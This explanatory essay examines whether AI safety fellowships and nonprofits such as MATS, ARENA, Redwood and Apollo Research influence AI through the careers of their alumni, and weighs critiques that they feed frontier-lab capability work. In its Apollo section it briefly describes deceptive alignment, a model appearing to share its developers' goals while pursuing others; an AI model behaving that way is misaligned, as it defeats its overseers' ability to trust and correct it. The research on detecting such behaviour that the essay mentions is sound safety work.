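# Do small AI organizations shape AI through the people they train?

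## How small AI organizations train people and where those people go

Small AI organizations are fellowships, research nonprofits, think tanks and niche companies that work on artificial intelligence but lack the money or computing power to train the most capable models. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train those models. Many of the small organizations teach people to do research or policy work on the risks of AI, and their alumni go on to work at frontier labs, in government and at other nonprofits.

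Gabriel Wu took such a path. In his first year at Harvard, he joined a group of seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to discuss threats to human survival. He then attended a winter bootcamp, run by the nonprofit Redwood Research, on interpretability, the study of how AI models work on the inside. Later he directed Harvard's AI safety student group and worked with the Alignment Research Center, another small nonprofit. He now works at OpenAI on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. His story is one of several in Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Capacity building here means increasing the number and skill of the people working on a problem, rather than working on the problem itself. Bergal, who makes grants to training programs for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy),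 concedes that she cherry-picked the stories to some extent.

Supporters of the programs think small organizations shape AI mainly through people like Wu, because alumni bring the priorities they learned to places a small organization could not otherwise reach. Critics object that the programs supply able staff to companies that are making AI more powerful. A third group expects little effect either way, since someone else would have filled most of the jobs and a single employee seldom changes what an employer does.

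### The programs

A research fellowship is a funded program, lasting weeks or months, in which participants carry out a project under an experienced mentor. One of the most prestigious is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), which Stanford students started while studying. MATS's *Summer 2022* page lists 31 fellows and 7 mentors for the first full-scale cohort. Its *Summer 2026* page lists room for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, with most of the fellows in Berkeley, California, and the rest mainly in London. MATS also moved to three cohorts a year in autumn 2026.

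MATS fellows work full time for ten to twelve weeks. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps when a project stalls. Midway through they submit a research plan, and at the end they present their results at a symposium. For summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, as well as housing, meals and travel. It has since raised the stipend to $19,200 and the computing budget to $24,000 for the cohort that starts in January 2027. About three quarters of fellows stay on for a funded extension of six to twelve months.

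About 2,200 people applied for the roughly 120 places in the summer 2026 MATS cohort. According to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of data from five cohorts, a language model first screened out applicants who fell short of a minimum standard. Language models then scored the remaining applications for research, technical and soft skills. About 600 people reached the last stage, where they applied to "streams", small groups that share a mentor or a research agenda, and each stream ranked its own applicants.

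Many of the mentors work at frontier labs, so a fellow may spend the summer with a possible future employer. MATS's *Autumn 2026* page describes a stream in which Anthropic pitches projects in a session, fellows take about a week to try some of them, and whoever pitched a project then supervises it. MATS says fellows from this stream often find long-term positions at Anthropic, Redwood or OpenAI. The lab's researchers propose much of what fellows in such a stream learn to work on, which complicates the claim that small organizations send their own ideas into the labs.

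Bootcamps teach skills and leave original research for later. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, ran its eighth round in London in May and June 2026. Over five weeks, participants studied the basics of neural networks, interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good outcomes) and how to design tests for language models, then finished with a project of their own. On one day they built GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch. ARENA received 571 applications; 27 people started and 26 finished. They guessed that learning the same material alone would have taken almost ten weeks, although one thought the structure and motivation had mattered more than the speed. ARENA acknowledges that the skills are equally useful for building stronger models, and one of its two main admission criteria is how likely an applicant is to pursue safety rather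 than general AI development.

Part-time programs reach people who cannot leave a job or a degree. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs participants with mentors for three months of remote work at 5 to 20 hours a week. It offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, and many successful participants had no earlier research experience. AI Safety Camp forms online teams that work for three months on projects the organizers have already chosen. It costs far less than MATS. In its appeal to donors, AI Safety Camp put the cost of an edition with 25 projects at $40,000, without stipends for participants, which is less than MATS budgets for the stipends and computing of two summer fellows.

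Other fellowships train people in AI governance, the study of the laws, standards and institutions that might control AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) brings fellows to London for three months with a stipend of £12,000, according to its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*. It also has an applied track for work other than traditional research. According to *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, outside bodies propose some of these projects, including the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. ERA runs a ten-week fellowship in Cambridge with a stipend of £10,000 and takes fellows in technical safety as well as governance.

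In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay compared nine fellowships and distinguished those that focus on research from those that focus on placing people in jobs. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), GovAI and ERA focus on research, while Talos Network, a European program, focuses on placements. The Horizon Institute for Public Service also follows the placement model, placing people with technical expertise in US federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks.

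Some research nonprofits train people by employing them. Max Nadeau was a student when a Redwood researcher offered him a job as a teaching assistant at Redwood's machine learning bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. He had planned to spend three days in the San Francisco area but stayed for six weeks. He then became an intern at Redwood, and now makes grants for technical safety research at Coefficient Giving. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do without human help, has given others early experience. One alumnus quoted by MATS tested GPT-4 for METR as a contractor before OpenAI released the model, and later co-founded a company that builds automated tests of AI systems. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told Bergal that MATS and Redwood represented different philosophies of how to get more technical safety research done. He found it very unclear which was better,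 though he thought MATS had proved at least competitive.

### The size of the sector

Kairos and Constellation counted over 20 research fellowships in April 2026 and expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to go through them that year. Kairos is the nonprofit that runs SPAR, and Constellation is a research center in Berkeley that houses several safety organizations. They found only about seven fellowships for other roles, such as running programs or communicating with the public, with around 300 fellows in total. They estimated that a few thousand researchers work in AI safety, so one year's research fellows would equal a large fraction of that workforce.

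The headcount overstates the size of the sector for two reasons. First, it apparently includes part-time participants. Kairos, which calls SPAR a research fellowship, reported 309 of them in SPAR's fall 2025 round alone, more than twice the size of MATS's largest cohort. Second, it counts some people more than once because they attend several programs. Kairos and Constellation describe a familiar path from BlueDot Impact's online courses, through ARENA and SPAR, to MATS and then a research job.

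It is less clear how many people move up through these programs. Of the 647 alumni in Clay's data, 12.4% had done another fellowship before the one he studied, and 11.1% did another afterward. He took this to mean that most fellows come from outside the usual sequence. But his data came from LinkedIn profiles, where people are less likely to list the junior programs, so the true percentages are probably higher.

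Much of the money comes from Coefficient Giving. According to Bergal, its capacity-building team has 11 staff, a third of the funder's AI grantmaking staff, and gave away over $150 million in 2025. Only part of that money went to fellowships. The team covers global catastrophic risks in general, although it now concentrates on AI, and it funds conferences, student groups, shared offices and the career advice service 80,000 Hours as well as MATS and BlueDot.

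### Where people go

The safety teams of frontier labs are the best-known destination. One fellow from MATS's summer 2023 cohort published a method for steering a language model's behavior, joined Anthropic as a research scientist, and has since mentored other MATS fellows. Other alumni join lab teams with no safety remit, and the second of the three answers above depends largely on how many do.

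Some trainees also go into government. Joseph Bloom, whose degree was in computational biology and statistics, went through MATS and now heads a team at UK AISI that studies how to see what models are doing and why. GovAI lists alumni in the US and UK governments and in the European Union, as well as at think tanks, universities and the labs.

Many people stay at nonprofits. Adam Kaufman did his MATS project at Redwood, took time off from college and has worked there since. Catherine Brewer spent time at ERA and GovAI before joining Coefficient Giving, where she now helps decide which governance projects to fund. The training programs also recruit their own alumni. Ryan Kidd took part in the MATS pilot, sent one of the organizers a document on how to improve the program, and now directs it.

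Some alumni return to universities. Respondents to a survey in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* included a doctoral student at Imperial College who was trying to turn an idea from the program into a thesis project, and a postdoctoral researcher who thought about alignment only in their spare time.

A smaller number of alumni start organizations. Marius Hobbhahn used his time at MATS to develop a research plan and find colleagues for Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior. Jesse Hoogland went on from the program to lead Timaeus, which studies how AI systems develop during training. MATS says that its alumni have started more than 30 initiatives and that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in alignment, transparency or security.

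### Safety work, capability work and the counterfactual

Such a figure depends on which jobs qualify. Safety work is research, engineering or policy meant to reduce the risk of serious harm from AI. Capability work mainly makes AI systems more powerful or more useful. A researcher on Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, who looks for ways the company's safety methods might fail, does safety work. An engineer trying to make a lab's next model better than its rivals at writing software does capability work.

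The two definitions can overlap because the first depends on the work's purpose and the second on its effects. In the survey behind *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, three alumni of the full program reported working on AI capabilities, and one of them described the job as "alignment and pretraining". Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of making a language model, in which the model gains most of its general ability by learning from vast amounts of text. Someone in that job may be trying to make a model behave more safely from the start, but a critic could reply that the same work also gives the lab a stronger model. A program's capability share, meaning the fraction of its alumni in capability jobs, depends on how such jobs are classified. Job titles are little help in classifying them, since both OpenAI and Redwood employ people as "member of technical staff".

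To measure what training changed, one needs to know what would have happened without the program, the hire or the grant, which even a perfect list of jobs would not show. Hobbhahn told Bergal that Apollo would definitely not exist without MATS. If he is right, the program's effect includes an entire organization. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told her that he would probably have found his way into the field anyway, but that his GovAI fellowship and an earlier grant got him there much faster. Nobody can directly check either man's account of what would have happened otherwise.

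Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have filled the same job, or the same place on a program, and done similar work. *MATS fellow selection* compared applications with the ratings that mentors later gave, and in three cohorts the applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in those ratings. Mentors rate only the people who got in, so the figures may understate how well the process separates strong applicants from weak ones. Still, they suggest that some applicants who narrowly missed a place would have done about as well as some who got one.

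Newly trained researchers seem easier to replace than newly trained managers. Kairos and Constellation report that many organizations get dozens of qualified applicants for a research post, but often five or fewer for a post running a program or an office, even when hundreds apply. They base this on their own experience and anecdotes from organizations they know, and they reported it while announcing a training program for managers and other generalists.

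## The case that trained people are a small organization's strongest influence

People who regard training as a small organization's best route to influence usually start with the multiplier argument. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal compares spending a little time on AI safety research or policy with spending it on bringing an equally able friend into the field for the rest of the friend's career. Recruiting the friend will probably achieve more, because a short effort adds a whole career of work. Bergal puts the gain at almost double the recruiter's own lifetime impact.

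Suppose a researcher with 40 working years ahead spends one of them recruiting and training a friend, who then works in the field for 40 years. Together they do 79 years of safety work, compared with the 40 the researcher would have done alone.

The result depends on two premises, one of which is about how good the researcher's own work would have been. If the researcher gets as much done in a year as fifty people like the friend, the researcher would lose more work by spending a year recruiting than the friend would do in an entire career.

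The other premise is that able people are easy to move. If the friend would have joined a year later without any help, the researcher gives up one year of work to gain one year of the friend's, for no net gain. If the outcome is uncertain and the friend would have a 40-year career, a year of recruiting has to raise the friend's chance of joining by at least 2.5 percentage points to break even. With only five useful years ahead of the friend, the threshold rises to 20 points. One commenter on Bergal's post guessed that perhaps half of the people entering the field in the next year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability. A reply pointed out that some university students do useful work within a year of first getting involved, so training need not take up much of even a short career.

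Another commenter asked why a person with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should move to AI safety at all. The sum above doesn't subtract the value of the career the friend gives up, which is right only if that career was worth little compared with the new one.

Bergal offers much more evidence for the second premise than for the first. In Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, 60% of respondents listed a program or organization her team funded among their four main career influences. She also quotes Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, who had expected to go into finance. A call with 80,000 Hours during his degree persuaded him to explore safety work without first being certain about it, and put him in touch with people who did it. He later nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but chose a year of safety internships instead. Other effects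 were smaller. Brewer thought that knowing people at Oxford who already worried about AI led her to take the subject seriously perhaps six months sooner, although this in turn led to her first fellowship.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* applies the same reasoning to a whole organization. BlueDot Impact has seven staff and has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time in AI safety. If the courses made each of those 1,000 about 10% more likely to enter the field, BlueDot would have added the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, but even at 1% the seven staff would have added about ten. The figure of 1,000 is harder to interpret because it would make BlueDot's alumni a large part of the field, even by Kairos and Constellation's estimate of a few thousand researchers. A share that large suggests that many of them had probably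 decided to enter the field before they took the course.

### How training shapes a career

Programs first shape the field by choosing whom to admit, and they look for people who already care about advanced AI. Kaufman had thought from an early age that an AI far more capable than humans would be frightening, but assumed nobody would build one in his lifetime. Nadeau had decided in high school that human-level AI was coming, but had no idea that anyone was working on how to make it go well. Both found people doing that work at Harvard. The program did not create the priorities of alumni selected this way, but because they held those priorities before it began, there is good reason to expect them to keep them in later jobs.

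Small groups drew Nanda toward AI safety research, but he learned much of the craft at frontier labs. He considers the theoretical research he did in his first internship close to useless, and his work in the second, at DeepMind, not especially valuable either. But at DeepMind he learned real skills and began to see safety research as something he could do for a living. He then joined Anthropic, where he worked on interpretability under Chris Olah and found that it suited him.

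Training also gives people a credential. Kidd, the director of MATS, told the podcast Into AI Safety that founders of nonprofits need references, and that MATS alumni get them from leading researchers, who often advise funders too. Alumni also leave with credible research, and a funder may then pay for three to six months of work on a first version of their project. Kidd added that MATS alumni were very likely to become good researchers anyway, so it is hard to separate the value of the credential from their ability.

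People who meet in person can also form a network. Kidd compared an online program for 300 people with a visit by the same 300 to the San Francisco Bay Area. Online, he could at best meet each of them once, whereas in the Bay Area each could meet some of a thousand other people. Visitors to shared offices also hear opinions that researchers don't publish because they would look bad in print. Kidd thinks a stay of about three months provides much of this benefit. But he says that of the great many people who came to the Bay Area in the summer of 2022, very few found work.

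Finally, peers keep a tentative interest from fading. Kaufman made most of his close friends in Harvard's AI safety group and thinks he probably needed to be around people planning careers in the field before he would seriously consider one himself. Wu remembers older students pressing him to apply for things and making sure he stayed involved. Bergal speculates that meeting others at the same stage, especially in person, makes people with a detached interest see the field as a real option.

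These stories are about how people entered the field, and they provide little evidence that the commitment lasts once someone has new colleagues and a lab salary. Personal ties can also lead someone to join a lab, as when several people persuaded Wu to join OpenAI.

Training people takes little computing power. A fellowship needs mentors, desks and stipends, and it can borrow mentors from the labs. 80,000 Hours points out that safety organizations cannot match the millions of dollars AI companies can pay employees, so they have to compete with arguments and ideas. These are likely to have the most influence on students and people early in their careers, before the labs start bidding for them.

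A small organization may also gain influence because its trainees want to leave. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI researcher David Krueger said that many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the most advanced models. They are partly mistaken, since some company employees report having little more access than academics do. But as long as researchers believe it, an organization without such models can help determine who goes to the labs and what they know when they arrive, though it will also struggle to keep its best people.

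### From MATS to Apollo Research

Bergal's fullest example of a program leading to a new organization is Apollo Research. Someone gave Marius Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI that surpasses human ability, during his first week at university in 2015. Hobbhahn studied cognitive science and computer science. To prepare for safety work, he then took a master's degree in machine learning and started a doctorate.

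In 2022 he began doing safety research on the side with a grant from the charitable Long-Term Future Fund. He had worried that such work might be financially irresponsible and might hurt his chances of a stable career. The grant made those concerns seem much less important, and it encouraged him that someone else thought he was good enough to fund.

He paused his doctorate and joined MATS in early 2023, with Evan Hubinger as his mentor. There he concluded that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others, and that nobody was building tests for it. Hubinger supported the idea of starting an organization to build them, and others in the Bay Area told him to try it even though it might well fail. Philanthropic funders then provided the money to start it.

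Apollo depended on more than MATS. Hobbhahn might not have founded it without the earlier grant either, and he could hardly have done so without the starting capital. Each funder and program might be right to claim all of Apollo as its own achievement, but adding up those claims would count Apollo several times. 80,000 Hours allows for this by crediting people who help others into the field with only a fraction of what those others achieve.

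Apollo also influences labs differently from an alumnus who works inside one. It tests models from outside, so its effect on a lab depends on whether the lab gives it access and acts on the results. But it can hire and train its own staff on a scale that an individual lab employee seldom can.

### Who agrees, and how far

Based on the multiplier argument, Bergal thinks many of the people who would only just get hired at Apollo, Redwood, METR, GovAI, UK AISI or Anthropic's safety teams would achieve more by founding an organization that trains others, or joining one early. She admits that she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work. Her view comes partly from her experience in 2021, when she split her time at Coefficient Giving between technical grants and capacity building. She came to think the capacity-building team had several times the impact, perhaps ten times. She believes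 the opportunities in technical work have improved considerably since then.

Kidd told Into AI Safety that the easiest gains now lay in finding "amplifiers", people who can manage others and also understand the technical work. He based this partly on a survey of 31 leaders and hiring managers at safety organizations. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he blames the shortage of people who build organizations on the field's culture. Many of its early figures were academics or individual contributors at technology companies, and they admired original research more than the ability to assemble and lead a team.

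Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, told Bergal that he agreed with her post, but he wants people who already do research to spend more time training others. He thinks research and training complement each other. If he is right, the multiplier argument involves less of a choice between the two, because a mentor who still does research has more to teach.

Buck Shlegeris was more guarded, saying he did not know how many of the people Bergal had in mind could found or shape such an organization, though he thought those who could should strongly consider it. He contrasted the philosophies of Redwood and MATS, which differ in who chooses the research. Redwood employs its researchers, so it controls what they study and can build up expertise over several years. MATS reaches far more people but leaves the choice of research to the mentors, and later to whoever hires the alumni.

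Shlegeris would not pick a winner, but he credited MATS with a part in a huge amount of research that he was glad to have. He also said that anyone who had followed a rule of thumb against working there in its early days had been badly wrong. His opinion carries some weight because he runs an organization built on the rival model.

The two models overlap in practice. Kaufman came to Redwood through MATS, and Redwood has also run bootcamps. Of the 329 people in Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, nine named Redwood as a main influence and six named MATS. Seven named Redwood's bootcamps in particular. The survey mostly covered influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new, so its results are weak evidence of which organization has had more influence since. Still, Redwood seems to have influenced careers largely by teaching.

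All of this support comes from people Bergal chose to ask, and Kidd runs a training program. 80,000 Hours reports that leaders across the field broadly agree that many people in research and policy should be doing capacity building instead, but 80,000 Hours itself does capacity building and receives money from Bergal's team.

### What the multiplier multiplies

In a comment on Bergal's post, one supporter of capacity building disagreed about why it matters. The commenter wrote that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research, and that most of it comes from helping others understand what is happening with AI, what is at stake and what might reduce the danger. The commenter also saw promise in tools that help countries or companies coordinate, and thought extra technical research was unlikely to make a big difference. The same discussion included the hope that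 recent recruitment would not produce many new lab employees.

Someone replied that newcomers who cannot contribute to research will struggle to find mentors and collaborators, because those people would gain nothing from working with them. Research skill may therefore matter even to people who eventually have influence through writing or advising. But if the first commenter is right, a program that spends three months teaching research methods is building up the less useful part of its alumni's work, and would do better to teach them to explain the subject to officials and the public.

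The multiplier also applies to harm, so a program that doubles the amount of work its recruits do doubles the damage if that work is harmful. Bergal accepts that capacity building can misrepresent important ideas to large audiences, alienate people who would have been sympathetic, or give power to people who make the field worse. She cites Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as one substantial negative, but still believes the good has outweighed the bad. 80,000 Hours considers bad outcomes much rarer than good ones, partly because people tend to notice when advice does not suit them. It concedes that people who never get involved are hard to survey and warns that the most capable people may be the easiest to put off.

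Errors can also spread through the choice of mentors. Kidd told Into AI Safety that MATS picks its mentors with help from a committee of experts whom Coefficient Giving would also consult about grants. The host, Jacob Haimes, called this a possible red flag for the program's independence. Kidd replied that the funder had discussed research directions with MATS more closely early on, but that MATS had made its own selections for at least two and a half years. Still, if the experts both organizations rely on overrate a line of research, the funder may pay for too much of it while MATS trains new people to do it, and some of those people will go on to mentor others.

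The argument also doesn't establish where a trained person will work. Bergal's sum includes a career in "direct work", which assumes that the recruit ends up in a job that reduces risk. Another comment under her post proposed a rough test for telling good programs from bad ones, based on whether a program mostly sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, or to positions where their main incentive is to help others form accurate beliefs. A fellowship whose fellows mostly go on to frontier labs could fail this test even if they all arrived worried about AI and left as better researchers.

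## The case that training programs supply capability work

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, proposed a rough test based on the incentives a program's alumni later face. He said it was not a complete rule, but he was fairly confident that he could predict which kinds of capacity building would turn out badly. He thought the worst of them undid what the best had achieved.

Many critics say training programs feed capability work, but they mean different things. Some mean that alumni take capability jobs. Others mean that safety research inside a lab helps it build and sell stronger models, or that safety staff make a lab look respectable and help it recruit. Still others mean that pay, status and access draw trained people to labs regardless of a program's goals. Counting alumni by job can test only whether they take capability jobs, because the other claims are mostly about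 people the count would record as successes.

### Alumni in capability jobs

People who learn to do technical safety research also learn machine learning. Safety organizations turn away many qualified applicants, who can offer the same skills to a lab's product team. If the programs train many more people than there are safety jobs, some of them will probably apply to product teams instead.

In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, three alumni reported doing capability work. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team. Another is a less clear case, because they were at a startup incubator, working on companies meant to improve AI safety.

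Ryan Kidd's *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (2023) responds to this worry. The median MATS participant was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates, so Kidd believed that most would have worked in AI anyway. MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth and on job boards, forums and Slack channels for people interested in AI safety. It paid much less than its median participant could earn in an industry internship, although more than comparable academic jobs. Applicants had to answer hard questions about AI safety and know the material covered in an introductory course. Kidd thought one extra safety researcher was worth several extra capability researchers, so a few alumni in capability jobs would not outweigh the benefit from the rest of a cohort.

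Three years later, it is harder to argue that participants were going into machine learning anyway. In its call for the winter 2027 cohort, MATS welcomes technical researchers "without prior ML experience". In December 2025 a MATS employee, Eric (2025), advertised the summer program on DMANET, a mailing list for researchers in discrete mathematics and algorithms. MATS also advertised it on a list for computational linguists. Some mathematicians who saw the notice might never have gone into AI without it, and if one of them joins a pretraining team, MATS can't say that person was already headed there. Wider recruitment therefore raises the possible harm, but it also raises the possible benefit, because a mathematician who stays in safety work is a bigger gain than someone who was about to enter the field anyway.

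MATS still pays less than the labs. Its stipend for winter 2027 is $6,400 a month, while Anthropic offered $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month, for its 2026 fellowship. The gap is smaller than it looks because MATS also pays for housing, meals and travel. A low stipend mainly puts off people who need or want the money now, while someone hoping for a lab salary later might gladly accept three months of lower pay in return for a mentor at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

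MATS also still selects for concern about risk. The listing *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* includes strong motivation for AI safety as a key requirement. MATS had applicants to that cohort rank the risks from AI, then scored each ranking by how closely it matched a reference ranking. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026), mentors later shortlisted 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth by this score and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. Even so, about a fifth of shortlisted applicants came from the bottom two fifths.

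The score may not measure concern about the risks well, because an ambitious applicant who cares little about them could learn which ranking MATS expects. Mentors barely favored applicants who had taken part in more kinds of safety program or course. They did favor applicants with references from AI safety organizations, which *MATS fellow selection* found to be the most informative kind of reference. The 2026 analysis cites a memo in which Chris Ackerman argued that MATS should select more aggressively for commitment to safety.

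Selection for concern has held up best of Kidd's safeguards, although MATS now applies it to about 2,200 applicants, many of whom its staff can't know by reputation. The pay gap remains, but it probably deters fewer careerists than it once did because a lab job is now a more familiar next step. The claim that participants were already headed for machine learning has weakened most.

Supporters have another answer, which depends less on any one program's safeguards. One person replying to Bergal's post argued that even if earlier capacity building helped bring the labs into existence, AI now attracts so much money and interest from elsewhere that any further acceleration is likely to be much smaller. A few dozen extra engineers would matter less to a large industry than to a small one. This suggests the harm is limited, but a program whose alumni mostly took capability jobs would still be a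 poor use of money meant for safety.

An alumni count can show how often people from training programs go into capability work, as long as researchers define that work consistently and follow alumni for several years. A survey taken soon after the program would miss any later move from a safety team to a product team.

### Safety research that helps build the product

Joe Rogero objects to lab jobs even for people who stay in safety work. He advises software engineers against them in *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (2025), published on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long concerned with superhuman AI. He argues that the labs mainly produce research that makes AI more capable, and that none is on track to solve the hard problems of aligning AI that surpasses humans, so helping them move faster brings a catastrophe closer.

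Rogero thinks most of the safety work researchers do at the labs either makes it possible to build larger models or gives the lab an excuse to do so, though he doesn't expect the labs to force safety researchers into capability work. Training models on human feedback, for example, helped make chatbots marketable. Interpretability might reveal how to make a model more efficient, and a test for dangerous abilities can give engineers a score to improve. He is also wary of scalable oversight, in which people use AI to help supervise systems they could not check unaided. It relies on building AI that equals or surpasses human researchers while alignment is still unsolved.

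Remmelt Ellen, who has helped run AI Safety Camp, reached a similar conclusion in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024). He added that researchers who study which capabilities a model might develop can inspire colleagues to build them. Managers can also tell safety staff to do commercial work and may fire those who refuse. Ellen had heard that Google managers were making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their time preparing Gemini, the company's main AI model, for release, but the story was third-hand and he said he could not confirm it.

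80,000 Hours disagreed. Benjamin, a staff member, told Ellen that lab jobs, even some outside safety, could be the best next step for some readers. The organization had argued that the line between safety and capability research was extremely fuzzy, and that much of the work that makes models more useful probably does not make them more dangerous. Ellen wanted to know the basis for this last claim. He also thought that people at competing labs could use the same reasoning to justify going faster.

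The disagreement depends largely on whether the methods that control today's models will still work on much stronger ones. If they do, a more saleable product is a side effect of useful research. If they fail, the research mainly helps a lab reach the dangerous stage sooner. Rogero expects them to fail, though he credits Anthropic and DeepMind with landmark safety research, including much of the world's work on interpretability. He would like more such work but doubts that one more researcher at a lab would improve the odds much.

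This objection also applies to what the programs teach. Another commenter under Bergal's post worried about methods that make current systems reliable enough to deploy but won't work on systems far more capable than people. The commenter no longer believed such work was mostly harmful, but thought most MATS research focused too much on getting through the next stage and put less effort into the later problems than they require. On this view, even a fellow who did that research at a nonprofit could help the labs, which can read and use what the fellow publishes.

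Alumni counts don't help test Rogero's claim, because people can agree that someone does safety research and still disagree about its effects. Testing the claim would require tracing particular methods from safety teams into products, estimating how soon the labs would have found them anyway, and weighing any speedup against any danger the methods removed.

### Safety staff and a lab's reputation

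Ellen also thinks labs benefit from looking serious about safety, because it helps them recruit idealistic people for capability work, lobby politicians and win over customers. A safety researcher could contribute to this without publishing anything useful to a product team, because their presence reassures others.

Organizations outside the labs can add to the effect. Ellen complained that the 80,000 Hours job board listed lab jobs in product engineering and IT support among roles its staff had "handpicked" to help readers tackle the world's most pressing problems. After he wrote to the staff, they removed one of the jobs he had flagged, but he found little else had changed. A commenter asked whether a recommendation from a group known for wanting to do good might improve a lab's image. The same question applies to a fellowship that uses lab researchers as mentors and presents alumni at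 the labs as success stories.

One commenter replied that if safety-minded people stayed away, a lab would still use safety to improve its image, only slightly less effectively, and would fill the jobs with people who were less skilled and less worried about the risks. The commenter argued that colleagues influence one another's beliefs, so a lab with fewer worried employees would take the dangers less seriously. The commenter thought it was probably worthwhile for safety-minded people to take even capability jobs, partly because a warning from an engineer is harder to dismiss than one from someone whose whole job is safety.

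Ellen answered that it was a mistake to consider only one person's decision. If 80,000 Hours and similar groups stopped recommending lab jobs and openly said why, a community might become less willing to support the labs. He would rather see less talented people take the jobs. This answer is a stronger objection to a training program than to an individual applicant, because the people who run a program influence many careers and choose which employers to endorse. But it assumes that losing the endorsement would hurt the labs, and Ellen did not estimate how much.

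OpenAI's recent conduct gives his suspicion some support. OpenAI (2026) announced a safety fellowship for outside researchers on April 6, partly to "develop the next generation of talent". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, the announcement came hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved two safety teams. The magazine also reported that OpenAI had dropped safety from the most significant activities listed in its tax filings. OpenAI can hardly have planned a five-month program in a few hours, but it may have known the article was coming. The timing is consistent with an attempt to protect its reputation but doesn't prove that this was the reason for the program.

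Friendships may also protect labs from criticism. Many people in AI safety belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In a comment on *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* (2025), David Manheim wrote that being friends in one community seemed to have made people less able to oppose the labs. If he is right, each graduate who joins a lab could make former classmates a little more reluctant to criticize it.

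A list of alumni jobs could not show how often this happens or whether safety staff help a lab recruit. Asking capability researchers why they chose their employer would be a better test, though they might exaggerate how much safety mattered.

### The pull of the labs

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, wrote in the same discussion that AI safety work within effective altruism was "a talent program for Anthropic". She later explained that there was plenty of helpful technical work to do elsewhere in theory, but she thought that in practice, training people for safety research that depends heavily on the labs mostly leads them to work at the labs. She also worried about the effect on the movement once its most able members made this their main occupation.

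This objection applies even to programs with good intentions. Fellows may arrive worried about AI and still prefer an employer that pays far more, has better models and impresses their friends. Bilal Chughtai was about to join a lab's safety team when he wrote *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab* (2025). One reason he gave was that he would see how frontier AI development worked and could better predict its course. A small organization can teach people a great deal about AI, but it can't easily show them frontier development from the inside.

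Ben West, who has worked on several small safety projects, replied that he too was often annoyed when people chose the status, pay and comfort of a lab over work he considered more useful. But he thought members of the movement still did far more than their share of the unglamorous work. He estimated that they usually made up less than 25% of lab teams that handle product misuse, but more than 80% of the people on the least glamorous projects he had worked on.

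West estimated what share of each team are effective altruists, while Elmore was talking about where effective altruists go to work. Suppose a lab team of 200 people is 20% effective altruists and a small project of ten people is 80% effective altruists. The lab employs 40 of them and the project employs eight. West's estimates are therefore compatible with Elmore's claim, although they do show that not all of them go to the labs.

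Since 2025 the labs have also run their own training programs. More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellowship, and the company says over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to work there full-time on AI safety. Anthropic's researchers propose the fellows' projects. The 2026 advertisement was for people interested in a full-time job at the company, and it named Constellation as Anthropic's official recruiting partner. Constellation managed the applications and interviews and ran the fellows' Berkeley workspace. A nonprofit that houses safety organizations was also recruiting for a lab, so Elmore's description is close to literally true in this case.

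Anthropic originally announced its fellowship for technical people who wanted to move into AI safety. Citing the program's success, it later expanded the fellowship across its teams. USC Viterbi's *Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice from the University of Southern California's engineering school, lists separate tracks for reinforcement learning and for machine learning systems and performance, alongside safety, security, and economics and policy. Fellows on the first two tracks might study how training goes wrong, or they might help make it faster. The expanded program therefore also brings people into teams where capability work is more likely.

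An alumni count can show how many people join labs, but not whether pay drew them there, a mentor recruited them, or they had planned to go from the start. It would help to know which offers they turned down, and whether otherwise similar fellows with mentors outside the labs made different choices.

Elmore's objection is weaker against programs that send many people to work outside the frontier labs. Rogero argues against working at a frontier lab and suggests that people with machine learning skills consider METR, Apollo Research, Timaeus or Redwood, and that others work on policy at nonprofits or in government. All four organizations need trained researchers. His argument therefore counts against a training program only to the extent that the program leads people to frontier labs or produces research that mainly helps those labs. A lab that can hire from its own fellowship also depends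 less on MATS to fill its jobs.

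## The case that individual hires change little

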